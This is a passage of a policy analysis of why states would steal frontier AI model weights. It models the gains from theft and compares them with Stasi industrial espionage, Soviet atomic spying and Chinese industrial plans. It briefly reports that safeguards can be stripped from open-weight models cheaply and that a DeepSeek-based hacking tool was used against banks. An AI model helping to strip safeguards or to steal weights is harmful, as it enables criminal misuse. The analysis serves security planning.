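The formula assumes that the thief can use the stolen model as soon as it has the file. In practice, the thief also needs chips and engineers who can set up an unfamiliar model. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*), which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200, a data-center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need about 20 of them to hold one copy of the model.

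Many governments could obtain 20 chips. That might be enough to search important software for flaws, but not to serve millions of office workers or run large numbers of research agents around the clock. A thief with few chips would therefore get most of a stolen model's value for a few uses and very little for the rest.

A stolen model may be worth just as much to a rival that is short of computing power, because the shortage also slows the rival's own progress. Suppose a rival has half as many chips, which halves both the use it can make of the stolen model and its catch-up speed. It gets half as much from the model each month but needs it for twice as long, so the total is ½ · D²/(2 · ½c), which is still D²/(2c). In practice the two effects will not cancel exactly, but export controls on chips could strengthen the incentive to steal a model even as they limit its use, especially if they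 widen the gap over time.

The value of stolen weights also depends on where the rival is located. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and they treat the United States and China as the producers of such systems. A Chinese intelligence service could give a stolen model to companies that already run similar ones. Most other states would have to limit themselves to small-scale uses, rent chips abroad and risk discovery, or share the model with a partner.

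### Stale models and repeated theft

A stolen model doesn't improve, while the developer keeps training better ones, so the rival can stay close only by stealing again. Suppose the developer's best model scores 6 points above the rival's, and both sides gain one point a month. The gap stays at 6 points, so each new theft gives the rival a model 6 points better than its own best.

| Thefts in a year | Months between thefts | Total advantage over the year |
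|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 3 | 54 |
| 12 | 1 | 66 |

The second theft is worth as much as the first. After that, each theft adds less because the previous stolen model is still fairly new, and the total cannot exceed 72. Monthly theft would probably add less than the table shows, since developers do not finish a better model every month.

For an intelligence service, lasting access to a developer's network could be worth several times as much as one copy of the weights. This gives the service a reason to stay hidden after stealing them, and perhaps to avoid using the model in ways that would reveal the theft. The developer can still prevent much of the damage if it finds the intruder after the first theft.

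### Models that speed up AI research

The assumption so far, that a stolen model has no effect on the rival's own progress, is becoming hard to defend. Toner testified that frontier companies increasingly rely on their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work, and that many AI researchers and chief executives think this could lead to a runaway feedback loop.

A rival with a gap of 6 points and a catch-up speed of 1 point a month would normally reach the stolen model's level in six months. If its research goes 50% faster while the stolen model is better than its own, it gets there in four. Without the theft, it would have gained only 4 points by then, so it is 2 points ahead, and it keeps those 2 points if it then returns to its old speed. Over the first year, the theft yields 32 point-months, compared with 18 without the speedup, and every later year adds 24.

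In general, if the stolen model speeds up research by a fraction b, the lasting gain is D·b/(1+b) points. Because the gain lasts, its total grows without limit the further ahead one counts. The same theft could therefore be worth far more to a state that expects to compete for decades than to a company that wants to win customers this year.

Nobody has published a measurement of b for a rival with stolen weights. For a thief short of chips, b may be small, because researchers need chips to run experiments as well as the model. The leader also has the model first, so the theft alone would not put the thief ahead. But if AI speeds up only the leader's research, the gap grows and the rival has more to gain from stealing the weights.

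The weights can help the rival's research more directly too. Toner notes that a thief can modify the model or build on it. A thief can also train its own models on as many of the stolen model's answers as it likes, and the developer can't cut off access by closing a customer account.

### Cheaper substitutes

Open-weight models reduce the value of theft for every state. If a government's own developers are 20 points behind the leader and their models are its only alternative to a stolen one, D is 20 and the theft is worth 200 point-months with c at 1. If the government can download a model only 8 points behind, the theft is worth 32 point-months. Its catch-up speed also becomes that of the open-weight developers, who may be much faster than its own.

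This substitute may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in November 2026 that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the states that depend on those models would face a larger gap and have more reason to steal from an American or Chinese developer.

Distillation can also reduce what a rival gains from stealing weights. Toner told the Senate that public evidence does not show how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, and SCSP concedes that test scores cannot separate those gains from the developers' own progress. Under the formula, a rival that could close half the gap through distillation would have only a quarter as much to gain from theft. A developer that blocks distillation may therefore have to guard its weights more carefully.

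A foreign government may also be able to rent the leading model as an ordinary customer. Stolen weights would then add secrecy, freedom from safeguards, and protection against losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how valuable that protection can be. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required licenses before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, including governments in allied countries.

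### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

No record exists of what a thief gained from a stolen frontier model, but the evidence on older technologies is unusually good. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) studies East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi secret police. The service's database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each.

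Glitz and Meyersson explain their method in detail in an earlier version of the study (2017). They matched the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds of the items they could place concerned computers, office machines and electronics. They then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in sectors where more information had recently arrived. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. They controlled for patent applications in both countries and the size of the initial gap.

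A simple comparison could mislead if the Stasi concentrated on sectors that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran one version using only informants already active at the start of the period, and another using the moments when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both showed somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. They also found no such effect on the gaps between West Germany and other developed economies, which had not received the stolen information. These checks make it fairly likely that espionage caused the improvement. The main doubt is that Glitz and Meyersson could not establish why the informants stopped reporting.

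In the published version, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. The 2017 version implied a smaller effect. It put the average productivity gap at 189% in 1989 and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. If a 189% gap means that West German productivity was 2.89 times the East German level, East Germany's relative productivity would have been only about 2% lower. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The effect was strongest where the Stasi tried hardest, as in electronics, where the 2017 version put the gap at 416%, compared with 562% without espionage.

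Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, which suggests that one excellent theft can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. The benefits were also larger in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier. This does not fit the D²/(2c) formula, in which a larger gap always makes theft more valuable. The likely explanation is that engineers who are far behind cannot make much use of advanced designs, which is also a problem with stolen aircraft data.

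This problem should affect model weights less, because a country with mediocre AI researchers can still run an excellent model if it has the chips and some competent engineers. Stolen algorithmic insights are closer to what the Stasi collected, so the East German pattern is probably a better guide to them than the formula.

Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, which they measured by patents. Productivity still improved once they counted all the information that arrived. They therefore disagreed with the historian Kristie Macrakis, who had judged the Stasi's technical espionage a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and theft took resources from domestic innovation.

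Stealing a model could seriously harm a rival if it crowds out the rival's own research. Suppose a rival that is 6 points behind steals the leading model and then relaxes, so its own progress falls from 1 point a month to 0.5. Compared with not stealing, it gains 18 point-months in the first six months and loses 18 in the next six, because it is still using the stolen model when its own research would have produced a better one. A sensible government would notice and increase research funding again, but the example shows why theft works best for a rival that keeps working as hard as before.

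### Whether a growing lead makes theft more attractive

One view is that a developer becomes a far more tempting target as it pulls ahead. The formula supports this because the value of a theft grows with the square of the gap. On SCSP's figures, the gap between the leading American and Chinese models roughly tripled between January and November 2025, which would have made a theft about nine times as valuable. Restrictions on buying access and the possibility of faster research both strengthen the argument. East Germany's experience also fits it. The country relied more on espionage as the West tightened its trade embargo, and the number of items the Stasi collected each year rose from 6,740 in 1979 to 15,658 in 1988.

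Skeptics can reply that stealing a model isn't worthwhile because it is out of date within months, the thief may lack the chips to use it widely, and anyone can download a model nearly as good. The measurements support the first reason, which is an important one. With a lag of four to eight months, one theft gives a rival less than a year of advantage unless the model also speeds up the rival's research.

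Fast progress does not by itself make the advantage from stolen weights small. If both sides improve faster and the lead in months stays the same, the stolen model is further ahead while the advantage lasts. A chip shortage also raises the weights' value in some ways and lowers it in others. The best argument that stolen weights are worth little is that open-weight models are available, but this argument weakens whenever the leader's models get further ahead of them.

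A growing lead therefore probably makes theft more attractive, though not necessarily in proportion to the square of the gap. The increase should be largest for a rival that has many chips and good engineers but is still clearly behind, which describes China better than any other country. It should be smaller for a state that could run only a few copies of the model. Nobody has put a price on a point-month, so we can't tell from this whether a particular model would justify an operation costing up to $1 billion.

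### Harm to others

A thief's gain can differ from the harm the theft does to others. Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany gained from its espionage, but that the spying had no detectable effect on productivity growth in West German industry. They point out that East and West German firms seldom competed for the same customers. AI developers often do, so a rival that avoided the cost of training by stealing a model could take business from the model's developer.

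A theft can also do great harm even if the thief gains little. Suppose a state already has a model as good as the one it steals, so that D is zero. If the stolen copy then leaks to criminals whose own tools are much worse, the criminals gain a lot and the public may suffer. This harm depends on what the model can do to unprepared people, and it may continue long after the model stops being useful to the state that stole it.

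Open-weight models give some idea of the danger. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from these models costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. They also cited public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the fall of 2026 had used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Britain's AI Security Institute called the misuse of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

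The House committees argued that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in cyber abilities. They cited a September 2026 report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month gap is weak evidence that the lag has shrunk from six, but it does limit how much extra harm a theft could cause. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April, criminals might have gained its abilities five months early. By September, they could download a similar model, so a leak of the original would have added much less.

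## Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project

The Stasi's database shows what a government gained from stolen technology, but little about why it put so much effort into stealing it. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is better evidence on that question because historians can compare what Soviet leaders learned with what they then did. If effort follows perceived value, the spying should have grown as those leaders came to see the bomb as more valuable.

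The Soviet Union both spied on the Western program and built its own bomb, and the two efforts are easy to confuse. The spying grew gradually from 1942 and never needed many people. The Soviet bomb program stayed small until August 1945, then became one of the country's largest undertakings.

The richest source on the spying is Alexander Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No.1*, which contains notes the former KGB officer took in the service's Moscow archive between 1993 and 1996. (The service changed its name several times, and "KGB" here includes its predecessors.) Many of the notes come from the file on ENORMOZ ("Enormous"), the KGB's code name for the atomic project. Other historians cannot check the notes against the originals, and they cover the KGB much better than its rival, the military service GRU. But some of them match telegrams that American codebreakers decrypted in the Venona program,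 which the US government began to release in 1995. For example, a November 1944 telegram about the young physicist Theodore Hall appears in both the notebook and the Venona decrypts.

The record of Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project is still incomplete. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports that the public knew of only two Soviet spies at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory until 1995, and describes a fourth.

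### The British report of 1941

Soviet physicists realized without help from spies that uranium might make a bomb. In February 1941 the physicist Maslov, relying mostly on papers published abroad, urged the defense commissar to organize military research in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*. At about the same time, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recounts this in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

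Moscow lacked evidence that another government took the idea of an atomic bomb seriously until October 1941, when it received the report of Britain's MAUD committee. The committee's six physicists had judged that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb and that Britain could produce that amount in two or three years. A Soviet agent, almost certainly the British official John Cairncross, had passed on the report. In the same month, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, briefed President Roosevelt on its findings. Roosevelt told Bush to explore the idea, but Moscow did nothing.

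Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that there were probably two reasons. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that was years away could not stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and the intelligence service, also suspected a trap. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria thought the reports were probably a ploy to lead the country into a costly dead end.

Beria's private views are hard to establish. The Independent's review of Holloway's book traces the account of them to a former KGB officer's testimony, and the service's veterans had a motive to blame Beria for neglecting their reports. The German advance would have been enough to explain any neglect.

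At this stage the KGB made inquiries but did not mount a campaign. In November 1941 its New York station heard that American professors were in London working on an enormously powerful explosive. Moscow asked its London station to check, but Cairncross could not find out why the professors had come.

### Flyorov's letter and a small laboratory

The reports became more alarming in the spring of 1942. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, told an acquaintance who worked for the KGB that he was working on a "radio-active bomb" and that the Germans were far ahead. Moscow thought that Hiskey had exaggerated, but it said the subject was of great interest and sent New York seven questions, including how the Americans separated uranium-235, how they meant to detonate the bomb, and what the Germans had achieved.

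Georgy Flyorov, a nuclear physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, reached a similar conclusion without any spies. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he got hold of some recent foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He inferred that Western physicists were secretly working on a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's biography of him, he sent a colleague, Igor Kurchatov, a letter with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

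Flyorov's inference from the silence was good because physicists had been publishing on the subject until recently, and he knew the field well enough to notice what was missing. (An AI developer that suddenly stops publishing may give its rivals the same kind of clue.) But he could not tell from the silence how far the work had got, and it is unclear how much his letter influenced Stalin. Holloway gives more weight to intelligence about German research. The physicist Abram Ioffe then drafted an order, which Stalin signed on September 28, 1942.

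The order was modest. *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), translated in the Wilson Center's collection, required the Academy of Sciences to set up one special laboratory, to build equipment by January 1943 for separating uranium-235, and to report by April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. A progress report from the same collection, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), shows that by February the laboratory existed, in Kazan under Kurchatov, but the equipment had barely progressed beyond a draft design. The Battle of Stalingrad took priority for people and materials.

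By then the KGB had already increased its spying. On November 28, 1942, Moscow told the head of its London station to take immediate measures to get more material on uranium, because the leadership was interested and intended to reach "a decision of national importance". This is the clearest example in Vassiliev's notes of leaders' interest leading to orders to collect intelligence. The leaders were not yet convinced that the bomb was worth a great deal and wanted to find out. Because spying can settle such a question with few resources, a government may increase it while still unsure what a technology is worth.

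Kurchatov evaluated much of the intelligence. In late 1942 he read the MAUD report and other stolen papers, and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. But an article on the Russian repository Libmonster quotes him calling some conclusions dubious and others "poorly substantiated", and he was surprised that Western physicists preferred to separate uranium by diffusion instead of in centrifuges. In March 1943 he noticed fragmentary remarks suggesting that a product of a "uranium pile", or reactor, could replace uranium-235 in a bomb. That product was plutonium. After comparing the remarks with what American physicists had published, he asked Soviet intelligence to find out about the Americans' later work.

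### Orders from Moscow and volunteers abroad

A KGB plan of August 1943 made ENORMOZ the main priority for one branch of its stations in Britain and the United States, the officers who handled scientific and technical spying. Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, reported the same month that results were unsatisfactory, especially in the United States. He partly blamed the fact that the KGB and the GRU were pursuing the same small circle of scientists, which wasted effort and risked exposing both. He asked for control of all the GRU's agents in the field.

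One of the agents who moved to the KGB was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the British bomb project. The GRU had recruited him in August 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. Britain sent him to New York in late 1943 with a team of its scientists, and he went on to Los Alamos in August 1944. The KGB had so little to do with these moves that it lost track of him. Three months later its courier learned from Fuchs's sister that he had not gone back to England.

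For most of the war the KGB learned more about the American project in London than in New York. One of its British sources, a scientist code-named Eric, had access to reports that the Americans shared with his laboratory. When a colleague lent him the key to the library that held them, the KGB copied the key. Eric refused payment and took offense when his handlers gave him more than his expenses. In November 1944 Moscow complained that the New York station had recruited only one agent for ENORMOZ since the work began, and that he did not know whom he was helping. The Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017) also describes failed approaches in America and early success in Britain.

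A few days after that complaint, the New York station reported on Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old who worked at Los Alamos and had gone looking for a Soviet representative while on leave. He first tried a company that distributed Soviet films. Its director refused to discuss military matters and sent him to a journalist, who took a written report from him. When that seemed to lead nowhere, Hall's friend Saville Sax carried a copy to the Soviet consulate. Hall said he wanted the Soviet Union to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at the peace conference.

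Earlier that year an unknown person had brought a top-secret document to the consulate, and the New York station had barely mentioned it to Moscow. Moscow was furious and accused the station of "leaving the unraveling of this problem to chance". The KGB did get some of its best material by chance.

David Greenglass is the best example of a source whom the KGB sought out. The US Army had posted him to Los Alamos as a machinist, and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a group of agents. In late 1944, on KGB instructions, Rosenberg briefed Greenglass's wife, Ruth, before she visited her husband. Greenglass agreed readily because he sympathized with the Soviet Union, and Moscow later supplied a list of questions. Even in this case, the KGB relied on a family tie and on a posting it had not arranged.

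Giving the project higher priority gained Moscow little where it could not draw on sympathy for the Soviet Union. In February 1945 Moscow was very keen to place an engineer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Americans enriched uranium, and offered to pay him extra. He did not want to give up a comfortable apartment in New York and a summer hotel in which he had invested $20,000. Six months of attempts to reach Hiskey also failed. Fuchs, by contrast, was a sympathizer and turned down $1,000 because he thought the Soviet Union needed it more.

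The sums Vassiliev noted were tiny for the access they bought. For instance, courier trips to Hall in New Mexico cost $400. Getting the same access without an insider might have taken a top-priority operation, if it was possible at all.

The volunteers weaken the claim that Soviet effort followed the bomb's perceived value, because Moscow's interest in the bomb did not produce them. But the bomb's importance was a large part of their motive. Hall approached the Soviet Union because he thought the weapon too dangerous for one side to have alone. An important enough project may therefore lead some of its own staff to spy, whatever priority a foreign government gives it. That government still has to make use of them, and the Soviet Union could easily have lost Hall when the film distributor sent him away.

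### Memoirs that exaggerate the network

Some participants' memoirs have made the network look larger than it was. In *Special Tasks* (1994), the former KGB general Pavel Sudoplatov claimed that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, and other famous physicists had knowingly helped the Soviet Union. Vassiliev's notes do not support this. In January 1943, recruiting Oppenheimer did not seem possible to the KGB. A year later it listed him as someone to approach, and in December 1944 it told its New York station that it knew only that he worked at Los Alamos and was a major authority there.

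Vladimir Chikov, another KGB officer, wrote about an atomic spy called "Perseus". *The Atomic Volunteers*, an article otherwise sympathetic to Chikov, says that the name is not in Venona, Vassiliev's notes or any other credible source. Claims that rest on either man's word alone are best left out of the case.

### Before and after Hiroshima

By 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientist in charge of the Soviet program, was convinced of the bomb's importance. In September he told Beria that the foreign effort was on a scale never seen in the history of science, while the Soviet one remained "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). Beria took charge of the program at the end of the year, and it began to move faster. Still, in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for the laboratory, and Holloway estimates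 that the whole program then had at most about a thousand people.

By this time the stolen information was very good. In June 1945 Fuchs handed over the design of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all reported that the Americans would test it in July. Fuchs's courier added that, if the test went well, the Americans would soon use the bomb "in real war conditions in the South Pacific". It is not clear that the courier's addition reached Stalin. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum he had seen no evidence that Soviet leaders knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

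At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Accounts of Stalin's reply differ. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, remembered only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter only a nod. Three Soviet participants, Georgy Zhukov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Andrei Gromyko, later wrote that Stalin had talked of speeding up the Soviet project. If they were right, Stalin understood the bomb's value before Hiroshima, but Holloway found no sign that he acted on it at the time.

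The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. On August 20, a Soviet decree set up a committee of nine under Beria, including the physicists Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, to supervise all work on atomic energy and the search for uranium (Wilson Center, *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices*, 1945). Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. In January 1946, Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest path, according to Kurchatov's notes, which the Wilson Center has translated.

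Official figures for 1951 put the number of people involved at over 600,000:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | Over 100,000 |
| Construction | Over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium production | About 100,000 |

Stalin had known for years that the Americans were building a bomb. His spies' reports had given him increasingly detailed technical facts but had not convinced him of the bomb's political value. In August 1945 he learned that it worked, that it could destroy a city, and that the United States might use its monopoly to shape the postwar settlement. His change of mind mattered because he could order 100,000 people to dig for uranium. Kurchatov had believed in the bomb for at least a year but did not have that authority.

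The end of the war probably also contributed to the expansion by freeing people and materials. But Germany surrendered in early May, and the requests Beria and Kurchatov made that month were still small. The three months between the surrender and Hiroshima are a short period to judge by, but the timing suggests that Hiroshima mattered more than the end of the war in Europe.

The spying did not grow as the bomb program did. Fitin wrote in August that Hiroshima put the atomic problem "at the forefront of our intelligence work". His service also criticized the New York station for failing to understand how much the leadership cared, for producing no new leads in 1945, and for staying silent about the bombings. The KGB then planned new stations in San Francisco, Canada, France and Germany, with five officers in Germany and two each in San Francisco and Canada. It also wanted to hire five scientists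 and send 15 young researchers to study in the West. These plans were ambitious for atomic spying, but they involved dozens of people, while the bomb program was about to employ hundreds of thousands.

In practice, contact with the best sources soon fell. In September 1945 Moscow learned that American and British counterintelligence were taking new steps to protect atomic secrets, and told both stations to suspend meetings with important sources for two or three months, though it let a few planned ones go ahead. In October the FBI detained one of the KGB's agents, and Moscow cut contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Rosenberg until further notice. The same public event that had raised the bomb's value to Stalin had also made the defenders more alert.

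The KGB had trouble regaining access even after the immediate danger had passed. Greenglass left the army in 1946, and in 1948 his handlers tried to get him back into Los Alamos. Moscow concluded he lacked the education for a useful post there. It then offered to pay his expenses and $125 a month if he studied at the University of Chicago, where he could befriend scientists, but he did not get a place. Fuchs, who had returned to Britain, still passed on material about the hydrogen bomb in 1948.

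Overall, the case supports a weaker version of the claim. Leaders' interest led to more precise orders, higher priority and better organization from 1942 on, and Hiroshima raised the priority again. The intelligence gained did not increase in proportion, because it depended on who happened to be inside the project, what they believed, and how closely the FBI was watching. Espionage also increased Moscow's interest, since stolen reports helped persuade it to start its research program, whose scientists then asked for more.

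### How much time the espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to Carnegie Corporation's summary of Holloway's book, the best estimate is that it could have done so in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence on the American bomb. That implies the intelligence saved roughly one and a half to three years. But an article on Libmonster reports that many Russian scientists thought the information from Fuchs had gained "only a year at the most".

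Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute in Russia in the 1990s between scientists and intelligence veterans over who deserved credit for the Soviet bomb. Many of the scientists had not known that they were using stolen information. Kurchatov could not reveal his sources, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and left his colleagues to do the work, which earned him a reputation for remarkable intuition.

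The most useful intelligence kept the Soviet program from making mistakes. Fuchs reported that plutonium nuclei tend to split spontaneously, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. This tendency rules out the simplest bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. Fuchs also described the alternative, implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates. Under pressure to work fast, Kurchatov and Khariton copied the American bomb. The Wilson Center's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) defined the first Soviet model as an analog of the American one.

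The lower estimate may be plausible because a bomb design was little use without the material to build it. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium, and it found the large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946. A search party that included Khariton had already found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which is as much as the lower estimate credits to Fuchs. Trouble with the first production reactor then delayed the program by about a year. Kurchatov had hoped to have a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss that date.

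The Soviet Union also did not use everything it stole. In the fall of 1945, Kurchatov's laboratory had up to 3,000 pages of KGB material that it had barely used, and the KGB asked Beria to have them translated and organized. Atomic secrets, like algorithmic insights, mainly helped people who already knew the subject, and those people still had to find the ore, build the reactors and check the results.

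Stolen research can mislead, as it did in the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. Fuchs gave the Soviets an early American concept that later proved unworkable. According to Holloway, who drew on the work of the Russian weapons designer German Goncharov, this intelligence started Soviet interest in the weapon, and one group of scientists pursued the concept without success until early 1954. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, used a different design by Andrei Sakharov, whose group had not seen the stolen material.

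## Chinese industrial plans and the choice of espionage targets

China's intelligence services have not opened their archives, so outsiders cannot read the orders given to Chinese spies, as historians can for Soviet atomic espionage. Outsiders rely instead on the plans in which the Chinese government names the technologies it most wants to master. CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets* quoted Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike, who called one plan "effectively a road-map of everything China was going to target". Michael Orlando, then the acting head of the US counterintelligence center, made a similar claim in Marketplace's *China's state-sponsored industrial espionage is part of a larger system* (2021).

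If China's industrial plans predict what its spies will target, an AI developer could use these public documents to judge how much China wants the developer's technology. The current plans name AI, so it matters how well earlier plans predicted thefts.

### What the plans name

China has written Five-Year Plans since the 1950s. According to *Why China Succeeds* (2026), a central department collects proposals, ranks them, drops some and combines the rest into one national draft. At the end of the five years, every central department and local government must report how much of its part it completed. The first two plans focused on heavy industry, including 156 Soviet-supported projects. Recent plans focus far more on technology.

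| Plan | Period | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic emerging industries, in the 12th Five-Year Plan | 2011–2015 | Seven industries: energy saving and environmental protection, information technology, biotechnology, high-end equipment, new energy, new materials, new-energy vehicles |
| Made in China 2025 | From 2015 | Ten sectors, including information technology, robotics, aerospace, ships, power equipment, farm machinery and medicine |
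| 14th Five-Year Plan | 2021–2025 | About ten technologies by Orlando's count, including AI |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | 2026–2030 | Semiconductors, AI, quantum computing, advanced materials, industrial software, biotechnology and others |

The summary of the newest plan comes from the security company PolySwarm. The Communist Party's proposal for that plan also called for "tackling key core technologies".

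These lists direct money and official attention. In a statement to the US Senate, Puglisi said the strategic-industry plans aim first to secure the Chinese market and then to build global champions such as Huawei. Most of that work is ordinary industrial policy, and many other governments publish similar priorities.

### From a published priority to a theft

A published priority can lead to theft even though none of these lists contains an order to steal. Officials have to account for their part of the plan, so an official who is about to miss a target has a reason to want foreign technology from whoever can get it. Soviet ministries sent requests for foreign technology to the VPK, which passed them to the intelligence services. No comparable list of Chinese requests to intelligence services is public.

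The requests could go to the military or to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) reports that the ministry conducts most of China's cyber espionage abroad and often hires contractors to do it. Contractors that want more business have to guess what their customers will pay for, using clues from public plans.

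An industrial plan can guide even thieves who have no contact with the government. An engineer at an American chip company may expect stolen designs to attract investors in a country that has promised to support chipmakers. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) found that in many cases of economic espionage against American firms, the suspects intended to start their own company or give the secrets to a small one.

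The government also rewards people who bring knowledge home. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) traces this practice from a 1950 appeal to Chinese scientists in the United States to the Thousand Talents Program of 2008, and calls economic espionage a significant aspect of the Thousand Talents Program. More than 7,000 people had taken part by 2018. Kao and Tadepalli note that most forms of research collaboration are legitimate, although several of their espionage cases involved the program.

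### APT1

The most influential evidence that spies follow the plans is *APT1* (2013), a report by the American security firm Mandiant. It describes a hacking group that had broken into at least 141 organizations since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. Mandiant had investigated many of the break-ins for the victims and tracked the hackers' servers. It assigned each victim to one of 20 industries using a business database and, where possible, the content of the stolen files. It then compared these industries with the 12th Five-Year Plan and found that the group had attacked at least four of the plan's seven strategic emerging industries.

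Mandiant made a strong case that the hackers worked for the Chinese military. In 97% of the 1,905 remote sessions it observed, the operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant traced the group's activity to Shanghai networks near the offices of Unit 61398, a military unit that does similar work. A memo from state-owned China Telecom also showed that the unit had received special fiber-optic connections in the name of national defense.

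The connection to the plan is much weaker. Mandiant itself concluded that the group "does not target industries systematically" and more likely steals from an enormous range of them continuously. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into the networks of 17 new victims in ten industries. Its victims included law firms, media companies and food producers. The hacking also began about five years before the 12th plan, so the plan cannot have prompted the early attacks. The plan and the hacking may both reflect what Chinese officials had wanted for a long time.

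Mandiant had no direct evidence of who received the stolen data. It plausibly inferred from the size of the operation that industry experts must have translated requests into instructions for the hackers. Its best evidence that someone used the data comes from a company the group hacked in 2008. The hackers read its executives' email for two and a half years, and during that time China negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant conceded that this might be a coincidence. If it was not, the buyer wanted an advantage in a negotiation, and no technology plan would have helped the company foresee the attack.

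### Requests from Chinese companies

American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 in May 2014. According to the indictment, a Chinese state-owned company had hired the unit to build a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. Other victims included a nuclear power company and a solar manufacturer. Nuclear and solar power fit the plan's category of new energy, but steel was an old industry involved in trade disputes. The demand for intelligence seems to have come from individual companies with specific problems.

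The US Trade Representative described a similar request in March 2018, at the end of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The China National Offshore Oil Corporation had formally asked Chinese intelligence services for information about American oil and gas companies and shale gas technology. The investigation also found that China supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain trade secrets. The investigation was meant to decide whether China's practices justified trade measures such as tariffs, and the Trade Representative chose examples for that purpose, without comparing attacks on industries in China's plans with attacks on other industries. The oil company's request is good evidence that firms can ask intelligence services to collect information for them, but it doesn't show how often they do.

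The Justice Department official Adam Hickey called Made in China 2025 "as much a road map to theft as it is guidance to innovate" and said that American prosecutions since 2015 had involved eight of the plan's ten sectors (The Washington Times, 2020). Jensen (2023) told Congress that China had carried out 90 known cyber espionage campaigns since 2000 and that their victims overlapped with the plan. About two thirds of that period came before the plan existed, so the plan can't have caused all of the overlap.

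### What a hacking contractor sold

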